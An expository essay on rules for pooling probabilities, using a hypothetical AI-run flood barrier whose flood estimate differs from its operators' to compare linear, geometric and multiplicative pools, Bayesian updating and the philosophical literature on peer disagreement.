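# Rules for combining an AI's probabilities with its operators' probabilities

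## The problem of acting on two different probabilities

Opinion pooling combines several probability judgements about the same thing into one. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) describe three climate experts who put the chance of more than one degree of warming within 20 years at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and who must give their government a single view. A pooling rule is a function that takes the probabilities of several sources and returns a single probability or probability distribution. A source is anyone or anything that supplies a probability.

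An AI that chooses by expected value (the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) needs one probability for each event that matters to the choice. Its estimate will often differ from that of its operators, the people who run it and on whose behalf it acts. If nobody has picked a rule for combining the two estimates, the software or the chain of command will apply one by default, usually by ignoring one of the estimates.

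### The barrier

Suppose an AI runs a river barrier and must decide whether to close it. Closing it causes a loss of 8, in whatever unit the operators use, whether or not a flood comes. A closed barrier stops any flood, but a flood causes a loss of 10 if the barrier is open. If p is the probability of a flood, the expected loss is 10p if the barrier stays open and 8 if it is closed, so the AI should close it when p exceeds 0.8.

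Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss rule. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) state that a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss L is worth taking when the forecast probability is higher than C/L. They also show why a bare yes or no is a poor substitute for a probability. For summer rainfall over Europe in 2014, they compared a single best-guess forecast with an ensemble, a set of model runs whose spread yields a probability. The single forecast was no more useful than the long-run frequency of rain to users whose ratio of cost to loss was high or low, and the barrier's ratio of 0.8 is fairly high. The ensemble improved on the long-run frequency for a much wider range of users.

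The AI puts the probability of a flood at 0.95, and its operators put it at 0.60. By the AI's number, staying open has an expected cost of 9.5, so it would close. By the operators' number the cost is 6, so they would leave the barrier open. Three common pooling rules give three different answers:

| Rule | Calculation | Pooled probability | Expected cost of staying open | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
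| Linear pool, equal weights | (0.95 + 0.60) / 2 | 0.775 | 7.75 | Stay open |
| Geometric pool, equal weights | √(0.95 × 0.60) / [√(0.95 × 0.60) + √(0.05 × 0.40)] | 0.842 | 8.42 | Close |
| Multiplicative pool | (0.95 × 0.60) / [(0.95 × 0.60) + (0.05 × 0.40)] | 0.966 | 9.66 | Close |

The linear pool is the ordinary average. The geometric pool multiplies the two probabilities of "flood" and takes the square root, does the same for "no flood", and then rescales the two results so that they sum to one. The multiplicative pool leaves out the root, and its result here is higher than either source's probability because it treats the operators' 0.60 as some further evidence for a flood. The river is the same in every row, so whether the barrier closes depends only on the choice of rule.

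The weights, which set how much each source counts, don't have to be equal. The linear pool would also close the barrier if the AI's weight were above about 0.57, compared with about 0.39 for the geometric pool.

The example is contrived so that the threshold falls between the pooled probabilities. If closing cost 5 instead of 8, the threshold would be 0.5, and both sources' probabilities and all three rules would lead to closing. But a system that makes the same kind of decision every night will sometimes face a case like this one, so it needs a rule in advance.

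One could also use a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Elkin and Pettigrew survey methods for doing this in *Opinion Pooling*. For example, a group whose members say 20% and 40% might adopt the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.4. For the barrier, the interval would run from 0.60 to 0.95. This preserves the disagreement, but the interval includes values on both sides of 0.8, so the AI would need another rule to decide how to act.

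The Maeslant Barrier, which protects Rotterdam from North Sea storm surges, is a real machine of roughly this kind. It is run by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch government body responsible for flood protection. According to Rijkswaterstaat's *Maeslant Barrier*, it closes automatically when the water is forecast to rise more than 3 metres above NAP (about average sea level) near Rotterdam, or more than 2.9 metres near Dordrecht, and a team stands by to intervene by hand if necessary. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes one software component that decides when to close and open the barrier, and a control system below it that accepts commands from both that component and an interface for human operators. The trigger is a predicted water level, not a probability, and the team's role is to override the software.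 An override replaces one judgement with the other, whereas a pool would use both.

### Terms and scores

A credence is the probability that a person or system assigns to an event. The operators' credence in a flood, for example, is 0.60. A fuller description of someone's credences uses a partition, which divides the possibilities into cells of which exactly one is true. If the cells are "no flood", "shallow flood" and "deep flood", the operators might assign them credences of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. These form a probability distribution, so they sum to one, and the credence in a flood of either depth is the sum of the last two, 0.60.

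The odds for a probability p are p/(1−p). The AI's 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1, the operators' 0.60 is 1.5 to 1, and the threshold of 0.8 is 4 to 1. The natural logarithms of these odds, called log-odds, are 2.94, 0.41 and 1.39. Log-odds stretch the ends of the probability scale, so the step from 0.95 to 0.99 is larger in log-odds (1.65) than the step from 0.50 to 0.80 (1.39). Two kinds of average can therefore disagree about the barrier. The average of the two probabilities is 0.775, just under the threshold. The average of their log-odds, which is the geometric pool, is 1.67, well above the threshold's 1.39.

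Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a credence on new evidence. In odds form, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event happens divided by its probability if the event does not happen. Suppose a forecaster's credence that a river will flood is 0.20, which is odds of 0.25. The forecaster then sees a gauge reading that is six times as likely if a flood is coming as if one is not. The new odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is a credence of 0.60.

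One test of a source's probabilities is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. A source is well calibrated at 70% if the river floods on about 70 of the 100 nights to which it gave that probability. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster who says 20% every evening on a river that floods on a fifth of all nights is perfectly calibrated but would never close the barrier.

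The Brier score also rewards a source for giving higher probabilities on nights when it floods than on nights when it doesn't. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a flood, 0 for no flood), averaged over questions, and lower is better. If the flood comes tonight, the AI's 0.95 scores 0.0025 and the operators' 0.60 scores 0.16. If it doesn't, the AI scores 0.9025 and the operators 0.36. A source has no reason to exaggerate under this score, because someone who believes the probability is 0.60 expects to score 0.24 by reporting it and 0.36 by reporting 0.95.

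The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the source gave to what happened. With the sign flipped so that lower is better, the AI scores 0.05 if the flood comes and 3.00 if it doesn't. The log and Brier scores differ most on confident mistakes. If the AI had given a probability of 0.99 and no flood had come, its Brier score would have risen only from 0.90 to 0.98, but its log score would have risen from 3.00 to 4.61. A source that gives probability zero to something that then happens has an infinite log score.

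Brier scores are linked to the money a forecast can save. Palmer and Richardson measure a forecast's value on a scale where 0 is what a user could save by knowing only the event's long-run frequency and 1 is what a perfect forecast would save. They report a 1966 result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy that the average of this value over all cost-loss ratios between 0 and 1 equals the Brier skill score, which is the Brier score measured against a baseline forecast. This is a good reason to care about Brier scores in general, but a weaker one for the owner of one barrier, who has only one ratio. A pooling rule could have the better average score and still do worse near 0.8, where all of this owner's decisions fall.

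### A short history

Mathematicians studied how to combine fallible judgements long before anyone called it pooling. Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns yes-or-no verdicts, dates from 1785. Dietrich and List trace the linear pool to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961, "or even Laplace". By 1986 the field was large enough for Genest and Zidek to publish a critical review with an annotated bibliography, *Combining Probability Distributions*. Philosophers came to the subject in the 2000s by asking how to respond when an equally able person with the same evidence disagrees with you. In a standard example from David Christensen (2007), retold by Elkin and Pettigrew, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 a share and the other $45. Adam Elga argued that each should give the two answers equal weight, while Thomas Kelly had defended keeping one's own view in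 at least some such cases. Fields like meteorology, with its ensembles, began to use machines as sources. AI systems that will put a probability on almost any question have appeared only in the last few years.

The equal "peers" that philosophers discuss are a poor model of an AI and its operators. The AI may have learned from decades of gauge records, while the operators know that one gauge upstream has been faulty since spring. Even when two parties look at the same thing, it is hard to say whether they have the same evidence. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) imagine two people who sex chicks by eye and cannot explain how they do it. Looking at the same chick, one is 0.7 confident that it is male and the other 0.9. They have the same sensory information, but for all they know, each is responding to different cues in it. An AI and an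 engineer looking at the same radar image are in a similar position.

### What the pooled number is for

People who combine probabilities are after at least three different things, and much of the confusion about pooling rules comes from running them together.

They may want the most accurate probability. The right rule is then whichever scores best against outcomes, whether or not it is fair to the sources. Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, point out that by this standard a dictatorship may be acceptable if the dictator is by far the most competent member of the group. For the barrier, that would mean using the AI's 0.95 and discarding the operators' 0.60, or the reverse.

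For a fair compromise, Martini and Sprenger ask instead whether the procedure took every opinion into account, whether everyone can accept the result, and whether everyone consented to the method. A dictatorship usually fails these tests. Dietrich and List add that in a compromise the parties keep their own opinions and use the pooled probability only when they act for the group, whereas in a consensus they come to believe it. An AI that leaves the barrier open because the pooled probability of a flood is 0.775 is acting on a probability that neither it nor its operators hold. That is acceptable as a compromise, though it would be odd to call 0.775 anybody's best estimate.

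The third aim is for one party to learn from the other's opinion. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg describe someone who hears only the conclusions other people have drawn from their evidence, and who wants the benefit of that evidence. Easwaran and colleagues distinguish this problem from aggregation, which looks for one opinion to represent a group and does not require any member to change their mind. They treat Bayes' rule as the correct answer for anyone who can carry it out, with the other party's report as the evidence. Suppose that, on nights that look to the operators like this one, the AI reports about 0.95 before 60% of floods and on 10% of nights without a flood. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the operators' odds rise from 1.5 to 9 and their probability rises from 0.60 to 0.90. The AI can update on the operators' report in the same way. If they say about 0.60 before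 20% of floods and on 25% of other nights, its odds fall from 19 to 15.2 and its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.94. Both parties now favour closing, but their probabilities still differ because each began with its own probability and its own view of how reliable the other is.

French (2012), in *Expert Judgment, Meta-analysis, and Participatory Risk Analysis*, divides the field differently, by context. The "expert problem" and the "group decision problem" each concern a single decision. French adds a "textbook problem", in which an analyst needs judgements that experts made for some other decision, or for none in particular. An AI that takes its operators' probability from last year's flood plan faces the textbook problem, and the operators might well give a different number if asked tonight.

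A rule that suits one aim can serve another badly, even when the sources agree. Suppose the AI and the operators both start the day with a probability of 0.50 that a flood is coming. Each then sees a separate piece of evidence and moves to 0.75, and the two pieces are independent given whether or not a flood is coming. If the aim is compromise, the combined probability can only be 0.75. Both parties want the barrier open at that probability, so closing it would overrule both. If the aim is accuracy, the combined probability is 0.90, because each piece of evidence tripled the odds and together they multiply them by nine, so the barrier should close. Learning from each other also leads the parties to 0.90, if each can infer from the other's 0.75 how strong the other's evidence was.

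Averaging works well as a way to compromise but is problematic as a way to learn from others' opinions. In *Learning from others* (2017), Bradley finds that adopting a linear average of conflicting expert opinions is compatible with revising beliefs by Bayes' rule only in trivial circumstances.

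## Averaging probabilities: the linear pool

Averaging is probably the first rule that most people would try, even though it fits badly with learning by Bayes' rule. In the linear pool each source has a weight of zero or more, the weights sum to one, and the pooled probability of an event A is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A).

For the barrier, the pooled probability is 0.95w + 0.60(1 − w), where w is the AI's weight. Equal weights give 0.775, and a weight of 1 on either source gives that source's probability. Because each source has the same weight for every event, the pooled probabilities sum to one over a partition whenever the sources' probabilities do, so they need no rescaling.

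### Two conditions that lead to averaging

Eventwise independence requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the sources' probabilities for that event. Unanimity preservation requires that if all the sources have the same probability distribution, the pool has it too. Aczél and Wagner (1980), McConway (1981) and Wagner (1982) proved versions of a theorem about these conditions. As Dietrich and List state it, the linear pools are the only rules that meet both conditions, provided the partition has at least three cells and the rule accepts every combination of distributions. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) adapts the result to sources that assign probabilities to logical formulas.

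The reason is that probabilities have to add up. Suppose the AI divides its 0.95 for "flood" into 0.50 for a shallow flood and 0.45 for a deep one, while the operators divide their 0.60 into 0.45 and 0.15. The equal-weight averages are 0.475 and 0.30, which sum to 0.775, the average of 0.95 and 0.60. Averaging log-odds separately for each event gives 0.475 for a shallow flood, 0.275 for a deep one and 0.842 for "flood". The first two sum to only 0.75, so the three numbers can't all belong to one probability distribution.

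The general argument is similar. Let x be the list of the sources' probabilities for a shallow flood and y the list for a deep one. Eventwise independence allows a separate pooling function for each event: S for shallow, D for deep and F for any flood. Since a flood is either shallow or deep, F(x + y) = S(x) + D(y). If all the sources share a distribution that gives a deep flood zero probability, unanimity preservation makes the pooled probability zero, so D(0) = 0. By eventwise independence, this holds whatever probabilities the sources give other events. The same reasoning gives S(0) = 0. Setting y to zero then shows that F and S are the same function, and setting x to zero shows that F and D are too. Repeating this with other pairs of outcomes shows that the same function applies to "no flood". So a single function G pools the probabilities for every event, and G(x + y) = G(x) + G(y).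 The only functions that satisfy this equation and stay between 0 and 1 multiply each source's probability by a fixed number and sum the results. Those numbers are the weights, and they sum to one because the pooled probability must be 1 when every source gives 1.

The theorem does not apply to a single yes/no question, which has only two cells. The pooled probabilities of "flood" and "no flood" only have to sum to one, so averaging log-odds also meets both conditions. So does always taking the highest probability of a flood that any source gives, which would be 0.95 here. Forecasters mostly answer yes/no questions, and the barrier's software prompts for an answer to one every night. Elkin and Pettigrew leave out the three-cell condition when they state the theorem, which makes averaging probabilities look better supported than it is.

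Even with three cells, the theorem is only as persuasive as its conditions. Dietrich and List give two practical reasons for eventwise independence. A panel can work through a complicated problem one event at a time, and nobody can change the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions. They also give two reasons against it. The condition makes the pooled probability of "snow or wind" ignore what the sources think about snow and about wind, which is hard to justify. It also conflicts with keeping events independent in the pooled probabilities when every source considers them independent.

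The most awkward consequence for an AI and its operators may be that each source must have the same weight for every event. Suppose the AI is better at predicting shallow floods and the operators are better at predicting deep ones. One might give the AI a weight of 0.8 for shallow floods, 0.2 for deep ones and 0.5 for floods in general. The pooled probabilities are then 0.49, 0.21 and 0.775, but the first two sum to 0.70, not 0.775. Using 0.70 as the probability of a flood would make the probabilities add up, but that number depends on how each source divides its probability between the two depths, which violates eventwise independence.

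### The accuracy argument

Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, defends averaging without assuming eventwise independence. His argument has three premises.

The first is that a group's credences, like a person's, are better the more accurate they are, and that all the members score the group's credences with the same measure of inaccuracy. The measure must be additive (the total is the sum of the scores for each event), continuous (a tiny change in a credence never makes the score jump) and strictly proper (anyone who holds a probability expects it to score better than any other). The Brier score and a version of the log score meet all three conditions.

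The second premise is that a group can't have a particular set of credences if there is another set that every member expects to be more accurate. Pettigrew compares this with choosing between two policies on sea-level rise, where it would be bizarre to say that the group prefers the second policy if every member expects the first to do better. But he doesn't think a group must share every opinion that its members share. For example, three scientists with credences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 all deny that the probability is 0.21, yet 0.21 is a good group credence.

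The third premise is a theorem. For any credences that are not a weighted average of the members' credences, there is a weighted average that every member expects to be more accurate. No weighted average has an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate.

For the barrier, this argument rules out the multiplicative pool's 0.966. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the AI expects 0.966 to score 0.0478 and 0.95 to score 0.0475. The operators expect 0.374 and 0.363, so both prefer 0.95. The argument does not rule out the geometric pool's 0.842, because on a yes/no question any number between the lowest and highest reports is a weighted average of them. For 0.842, the weight on the AI is 0.69.

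The argument is stronger with three cells. The geometric pool over "no flood", "shallow flood" and "deep flood" gives a shallow flood 0.54, which is higher than both the AI's 0.50 and the operators' 0.45. Both parties would expect a linear pool with a weight of 0.61 on the AI to have a lower Brier score. However, Pettigrew requires only that the group's credences match a linear pool for some choice of weights. He leaves open what the weights mean and how to set them.

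The argument works with either the Brier score or the log score, but it can fail if the measure of inaccuracy is not strictly proper. Pettigrew's example of an improper measure is the plain distance between the probability and the outcome. Under that measure, anyone whose probability is above 0.5 expects a probability of 1 to score best. The AI and its operators would then agree that 1 is better than their average of 0.775, and the second premise would rule out the average. That seems a better reason to reject the measure than to reject averaging. The assumption that both parties use the same measure is more doubtful. The AI's developers may have trained it on the log score, while the operators may care about squared error. If the measures differ and there are three or more cells, the argument could fail to rule out some credences that are not weighted averages.

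The measure of distance matters more in a related argument, that the pool should be the distribution closest, on average, to the sources' distributions. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows that squared distance leads to the linear pool. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a logarithmic measure from information theory, depends on the direction in which two distributions are compared, and one direction leads to the geometric pool and the other to the linear pool. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, prove that the Pearson χ²-divergence leads to a weighted harmonic mean. So this argument can't settle the choice of rule until the parties agree on a measure.

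Sarah Moss (2011) had already derived the linear pool from accuracy by requiring the group to minimise the weighted average of its members' expected inaccuracies. Pettigrew objects that this begs the question, because it assumes that averaging is the right way to combine the members' numbers.

Elkin and Pettigrew offer another argument for averaging, aimed at someone who has no opinion of their own and could pick a source at random. The squared error of an equal-weight average is never higher than the average of the sources' squared errors. For the barrier, the average has a squared error of 0.051 if a flood comes, against an expected 0.081 for a random pick. If no flood comes, the figures are 0.601 and 0.631, and the geometric pool does worse than both, at 0.709. This argument also depends on the scoring rule, because the geometric pool has the same guarantee under the log score.

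### New evidence and old weights

Suppose both sources consider a new gauge reading four times as likely if no flood is coming as if one is. Bayes' rule then divides each source's odds of a flood by four.

| | Before the reading | After the reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.95 | 0.826 |
| Operators | 0.60 | 0.273 |
| Update both sources, then average | – | 0.549 |
| Average first, then update | 0.775 | 0.463 |

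Everyone has the same evidence and interprets it the same way, but the result depends on when the averaging happens. Both results are below the 0.8 threshold, so the barrier stays open tonight. With a threshold of 0.5, the barrier would close under one order but not the other.

The discrepancy arises because the reading is also evidence about the sources. Suppose the reading has probability 0.2 if a flood is coming and 0.8 if not. Before it arrived, the AI should have given it a probability of 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.23, and the operators 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.44. Applying Bayes' rule to the average increases the operators' weight because they found the reading less surprising, but averaging the updated probabilities with the old weights omits this adjustment.

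A formula that Pettigrew credits to Howard Raiffa (1968) gives the weights that remove the discrepancy. Each source's new weight is its old weight times the probability it gave to the evidence, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. The AI's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.23 / (0.23 + 0.44) = 0.343, the operators' rises to 0.657, and the average of the updated probabilities becomes 0.463. Albert Madansky (1964) proved that if the weights stay fixed, the two orders give the same result only when one source has all the weight, the sources gave the evidence the same probability, or they agree about the event after updating on the evidence.

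Pettigrew accepts that the weights should change, since a source that expected what happened deserves a little more trust. Julia Staffel (2015) objects that the changes can be far too large. Suppose two pollsters, Ann and Nate, have equally good records over long careers, and each has a weight of 0.5. Ann gives an event 0.8, Nate gives it 0.2, and it happens. That single result raises Ann's weight to 0.8. If she then gives a second event 0.9 and Nate gives it 0.1, the pool gives it 0.74, so Nate's doubts count for little.

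Pettigrew replies that one good call by Nate could restore the balance just as fast. He also points to a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. After 500 heads and 500 tails, an observer who started out undecided still gives each bias a probability of 0.5. One more head raises the probability of the 80% bias to 0.8, and nobody thinks that irrational. The comparison works if a source's weight is the probability that it has the right distribution, assuming that one of the two does. It is much less convincing if the weight measures reliability shown over a thousand nights, because one gauge reading should then barely change it.

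Hannes Leitgeb (2016) instead keeps the weights fixed and replaces Bayes' rule with another way of updating. It is simpler for the barrier's owner to pool once, early in the evening, and then apply Bayes' rule to the pooled probability, which has the same effect as Raiffa's weights. This only works if the software receives the two probabilities before the evidence comes in. If the operators have already taken the gauge into account when they report, the software also needs their earlier estimate of how likely the reading was.

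### Staying within the range

A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest reports. In favour of this limit, Elkin and Pettigrew mention research finding that people's estimates often fall on both sides of the truth. That finding supports averaging estimates of a quantity, such as tomorrow's water level. But a flood either happens or it doesn't, so probabilities of 0.60 and 0.95 are both too low if it happens and both too high if it doesn't.

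Keeping the combined probability within the range of the sources' probabilities makes sense when the sources have the same evidence and differ only in how they judge it. It is a fault when they have different evidence that points the same way. In a case from Christensen (2009), a doctor is 97% confident about a drug dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident in the same dose. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence, though the colleague's opinion looks like a reason to raise it. Partly for this reason, some forecasters move averages closer to 0 or 1.

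Pettigrew has an example in which the average is even further off. Two historians search separate archives for a pair of documents that would together prove a controversial theory. Each finds one document and thinks it very unlikely that the other historian has found theirs. Both therefore give the theory a low probability, so any average is also low, even though they have the proof between them. Pettigrew answers that the low average correctly summarizes what the historians currently think. To find out what they know between them, they should first tell each other their credences, then update, and only then average. In the earlier example of two parties who both reach 0.75 from independent evidence, each would first move to 0.90, leaving no disagreement for the average to resolve.

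## Multiplying probabilities: the geometric and multiplicative pools

The linear pool has two drawbacks for a barrier that someone must run every night. Its result depends on whether shared evidence arrives before or after pooling, and when two sources reach the same probability from separate evidence, it returns that probability rather than a higher one. Multiplying probabilities instead of adding them can remove either drawback. The geometric pool gives the same result regardless of when shared evidence arrives, and the multiplicative pool counts agreement as further evidence.

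### Averaging log-odds

For each cell x of a partition, the geometric pool raises every source's probability to the power of that source's weight and multiplies the results:

P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ.

The weights are zero or more and sum to one, as in the linear pool. The constant c rescales the products to sum to one over the partition. Koliander and colleagues call this rule log-linear pooling, and Elkin and Pettigrew treat it as a kind of multiplicative pooling, so the names in the literature overlap.

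Suppose the AI gives "no flood", "shallow flood" and "deep flood" probabilities of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45, and the operators give them 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. With equal weights, multiplying the square roots of the two probabilities for each outcome gives 0.141, 0.474 and 0.260. These sum to 0.876, so rescaling gives 0.16, 0.54 and 0.30. The probability of a flood of either depth is then 0.838. The same rule gives 0.842 when the only outcomes are "flood" and "no flood", because the result depends on how finely the sources divide the possibilities.

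On a yes/no question, dividing the pooled probability of "flood" by that of "no flood" cancels the constant c and leaves

pooled odds = odds₁^w₁ × odds₂^w₂ × … × oddsₙ^wₙ.

Taking logarithms turns the powers into multiples and the product into a sum, so the pooled log-odds are the weighted average of the sources' log-odds. The barrier's log-odds of 2.94 and 0.41 average to 1.67, a probability of 0.842. An average lies between the lowest and highest values, so on a yes/no question this pool also stays within the range of the reports.

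The geometric pool gives a source more influence as it approaches certainty. If the AI moved from 0.95 to 0.99, the linear pool would rise only from 0.775 to 0.795, still below the 0.8 threshold, while the geometric pool would rise from 0.842 to 0.924.

### Evidence that every source has

External Bayesianity requires that updating every source on the same evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. In *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, Wagner (2010) calls this evidence "jointly perceived" and credits Madansky (1964) with the first study of the property.

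The proof for the geometric pool is short. Let L(x) be the probability of the evidence if x is the true cell. Bayes' rule multiplies a source's probability for x by L(x) and then rescales. If the sources update first, the pool is proportional to

[P₁(x)L(x)]^w₁ × … × [Pₙ(x)L(x)]^wₙ = P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ × L(x)^(w₁ + … + wₙ).

The weights sum to one, so the last factor is L(x). Pooling first and then updating also gives the product of the weighted probabilities times L(x). The two resulting distributions are proportional to the same expression and each sums to one, so they are identical.

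The gauge reading that was four times as likely without a flood illustrates this. It lowers the AI's odds from 19 to 4.75 and the operators' from 1.5 to 0.375. The geometric average of the new odds is 1.33, a probability of 0.572. Pooling first gives odds of 5.34, and dividing those by four gives the same 1.33. The linear pool gave 0.549 when the update came first and 0.463 when the pooling came first.

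Dietrich and List point out that a rule without this property invites manipulation. Someone who holds relevant information can change the result by choosing when to disclose it, perhaps with good intentions. Under the linear pool, an operator who wanted the barrier open could lower the probability to 0.463 by withholding the gauge reading until after the pooling. Under the geometric pool, the operator would gain nothing by waiting.

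A rule with fixed weights gets this property by ignoring how well each source predicted the evidence. The AI had given the gauge reading a probability of 0.23 and the operators 0.44, but the geometric pool does not shift any weight to the operators. An owner who thinks the AI's lower probability makes it less reliable has to change the weights separately. Dietrich and List do allow the weights to depend on the reports, provided that updating the reports on shared evidence never changes the weights. On a yes/no question, shared evidence moves both sources' log-odds by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. For the AI and its operators, the gap is 2.54 both before and after the reading. The owner could therefore lower the AI's weight whenever the gap exceeds 3, say, and the pool would remain externally Bayesian.

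Other rules can also be externally Bayesian, so a proof that singles out the geometric pool needs further conditions. Genest (1984) found one set, and Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) found another. Koliander and colleagues state both results for probability densities, which spread probability over a continuous quantity such as tomorrow's water level, assuming that every source gives every possible value a positive density.

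In Genest's version, the pooled density at each water level must depend only on the sources' densities at that level, apart from rescaling, and the same function must apply at every level. The geometric pool is the only externally Bayesian rule that meets these conditions. Genest, McConway and Schervish let the function differ between levels but also require unanimity preservation. Without unanimity preservation, the pool may contain an extra fixed factor, which could represent the opinion of whoever does the pooling. For a partition into separate cells, some weights may then be negative.

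Dietrich and List regard the extra conditions as technical and not obviously compelling in themselves. The argument for the geometric pool also has a gap on yes/no questions, as the argument for the linear pool did. On such a question, a rule that always takes the higher of two probabilities preserves unanimity, and it is externally Bayesian because a reading that divides both odds by four also divides the higher odds by four. So external Bayesianity is a good reason to prefer the geometric pool to the linear pool for the barrier, but other rules satisfy it too.

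### The veto

If a source with any positive weight gives a cell a probability of zero, the geometric pool does too, whatever probabilities the other sources give it. Suppose the AI gives a deep flood zero and the operators give it 0.15. An equal-weight linear pool gives 0.075. The geometric pool gives zero, and no later gauge reading can change that, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the zero by another number. If the AI is certain of a flood and the operators are certain there won't be one, both products are zero and the pool is undefined. For this reason, Dietrich and List define the rule only for sources that give every cell a positive probability.

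A veto is sometimes right. An engineer with proof that the river can't reach the upper mark is entitled to rule out a deep flood, and an average would still give it a positive probability because of people who haven't seen the proof. But a zero can also come from a software fault, or from a display that rounds 0.0004 to three decimal places.

Forbidding reports of exactly zero only reduces the problem. If the AI reports 0.0001 and the operators 0.60, the geometric pool is 0.012. If the AI instead reports 0.000001, the geometric pool falls to 0.0012. The linear pool is about 0.30 in both cases. The software's designers should therefore deliberately choose the smallest probability it accepts.

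### Evidence that only one source has

Suppose that tonight the AI has satellite data, while its operators have different evidence, a call from a lock-keeper upstream. Both started from a prior (the probability they held before this evidence) of 0.10, the share of such nights on which the river floods. This is equivalent to odds of 1 to 9. The AI's evidence multiplied its odds by 171, giving 19, and the operators' evidence multiplied theirs by 13.5, giving 1.5.

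Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the prior odds by both numbers, provided the two pieces are independent given whether or not a flood is coming. This gives odds of 256.5, or a probability of 0.996. Multiplying the two reports' odds and dividing by the prior odds gives the same result: 19 × 1.5 / (1/9) = 256.5. The division is necessary because each report already includes the prior, so their product counts it twice.

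The combined probability is higher than both reports because neither includes the other's evidence. The operators' 0.60 is lower than the AI's 0.95, but it still supports a flood, because they moved up from 0.10 after finding strong signs of one somewhere the AI had not looked.

The general form of the multiplicative pool is

P(x) = c × P₀(x) × P₁(x) × P₂(x) × … × Pₙ(x),

where P₀ is a fixed correction that Dietrich and List call the calibrating function. With a shared prior p, they set P₀(x) proportional to 1/p(x)^(n−1), which removes all but one of the n copies of the prior. If the prior is uniform, the correction has no effect and the rule reduces to the plain product, which gave 0.966 for the barrier. That number is right only for a river that floods on half of all such nights.

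Dietrich (2010), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, derives the formula with the prior correction and introduces it by asking what probability a group should give a hypothesis when every member gives it 70%. If they all have the same information, 70% is a sensible answer. If each has private information, the answer depends on the probability they started with. For two people who started at 50%, the formula gives 84%. If they started at 70%, their evidence was neutral and the answer stays at 70%. If they started at 90%, both found evidence against the hypothesis, and the answer is 38%.

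The formula needs only each person's probability before and after seeing their evidence, so nobody has to describe the evidence itself. Dietrich considers this an advantage when the evidence is too complex or personal to put into words. There are also no weights to choose. But someone has to know the prior, which pooling rules normally ignore. For an AI trained on decades of river data, the probability before tonight's evidence may not be obvious, and the long-run frequency of floods is probably the best substitute. The exact prior matters little for the barrier decision, because with reports of 0.95 and 0.60, the pool is above the threshold of 0.8 for any shared prior below about 0.88.

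The main concern is the independence assumption. Dietrich requires independence only given the truth of a hypothesis, because evidence from different people is hardly ever independent outright. If one juror notices suspicious behaviour, guilt becomes more likely, which makes it more likely that a second juror will notice some too. That connection disappears once we take guilt or innocence as given, but others can remain. If the satellite model and the lock-keeper relied on the same wrong tide table, they could both be mistaken on the same night, and 0.996 would be far too high.

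If the sources start from different priors, Dietrich and List give the group its own prior. They suggest the geometric pool of the individual priors, because those rest on the same background information. Suppose the AI started at 0.10 and the operators at 0.20. The group's prior odds are the geometric average of 1/9 and 1/4, which is 1/6. The AI's evidence still multiplies the odds by 171, but the operators' evidence now multiplies them by only 6, because the operators started closer to 0.60. The pooled odds are 171 to 1, a probability of 0.994.

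Dietrich and List base their case for multiplication on a condition they call individualwise Bayesianity. A piece of evidence must have the same effect on the pool whether one source receives it before pooling or the group receives it afterwards. They prove that the multiplicative pools are the only rules that meet this condition when every source gives every cell a positive probability.

The proof starts with every source holding the uniform distribution, and P₀ is the rule's output in that case. The first source can reach any other distribution P₁ by updating the uniform distribution on evidence whose likelihoods are proportional to P₁. By the condition, this update can be applied after pooling instead, which multiplies P₀ by P₁. Repeating the step for each source gives P₀ × P₁ × … × Pₙ, which is the multiplicative pool.

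### Upco and the order of consultation

Easwaran and colleagues consider one person who hears another's opinion. Their rule, upco (short for "updating on the credences of others"), multiplies the listener's odds by the odds that the other person reports, without correcting for the prior. They offer it as a shortcut for people who can't carry out a full Bayesian calculation.

The shortcut agrees exactly with Bayes' rule if the listener has certain expectations about the speaker. Suppose the speaker rounds to the nearest tenth. If the event is going to happen, the listener expects a report of 0.1 with probability 1/55, 0.2 with probability 2/55, and so on up to 1 with probability 10/55. If it isn't, the listener expects a report of 0 with probability 10/55, 0.1 with probability 9/55, and so on up to 0.9 with probability 1/55. A report of 0.9 is then 9 times as likely if the event is going to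 happen as if it isn't, and this likelihood ratio equals the odds the speaker reported. The shortcut still agrees with Bayes' rule if the listener expects a cautious speaker who mostly stays near 0.5, as long as the likelihood ratios are the same.

Christensen's doctors, who were 97% and 96% confident in the same dose, both end up above 99.8% under upco. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy. The increase in confidence is reasonable if each doctor worked out the dose separately, because two careful people are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, but if they looked it up in the same faulty handbook, the second opinion adds very little.

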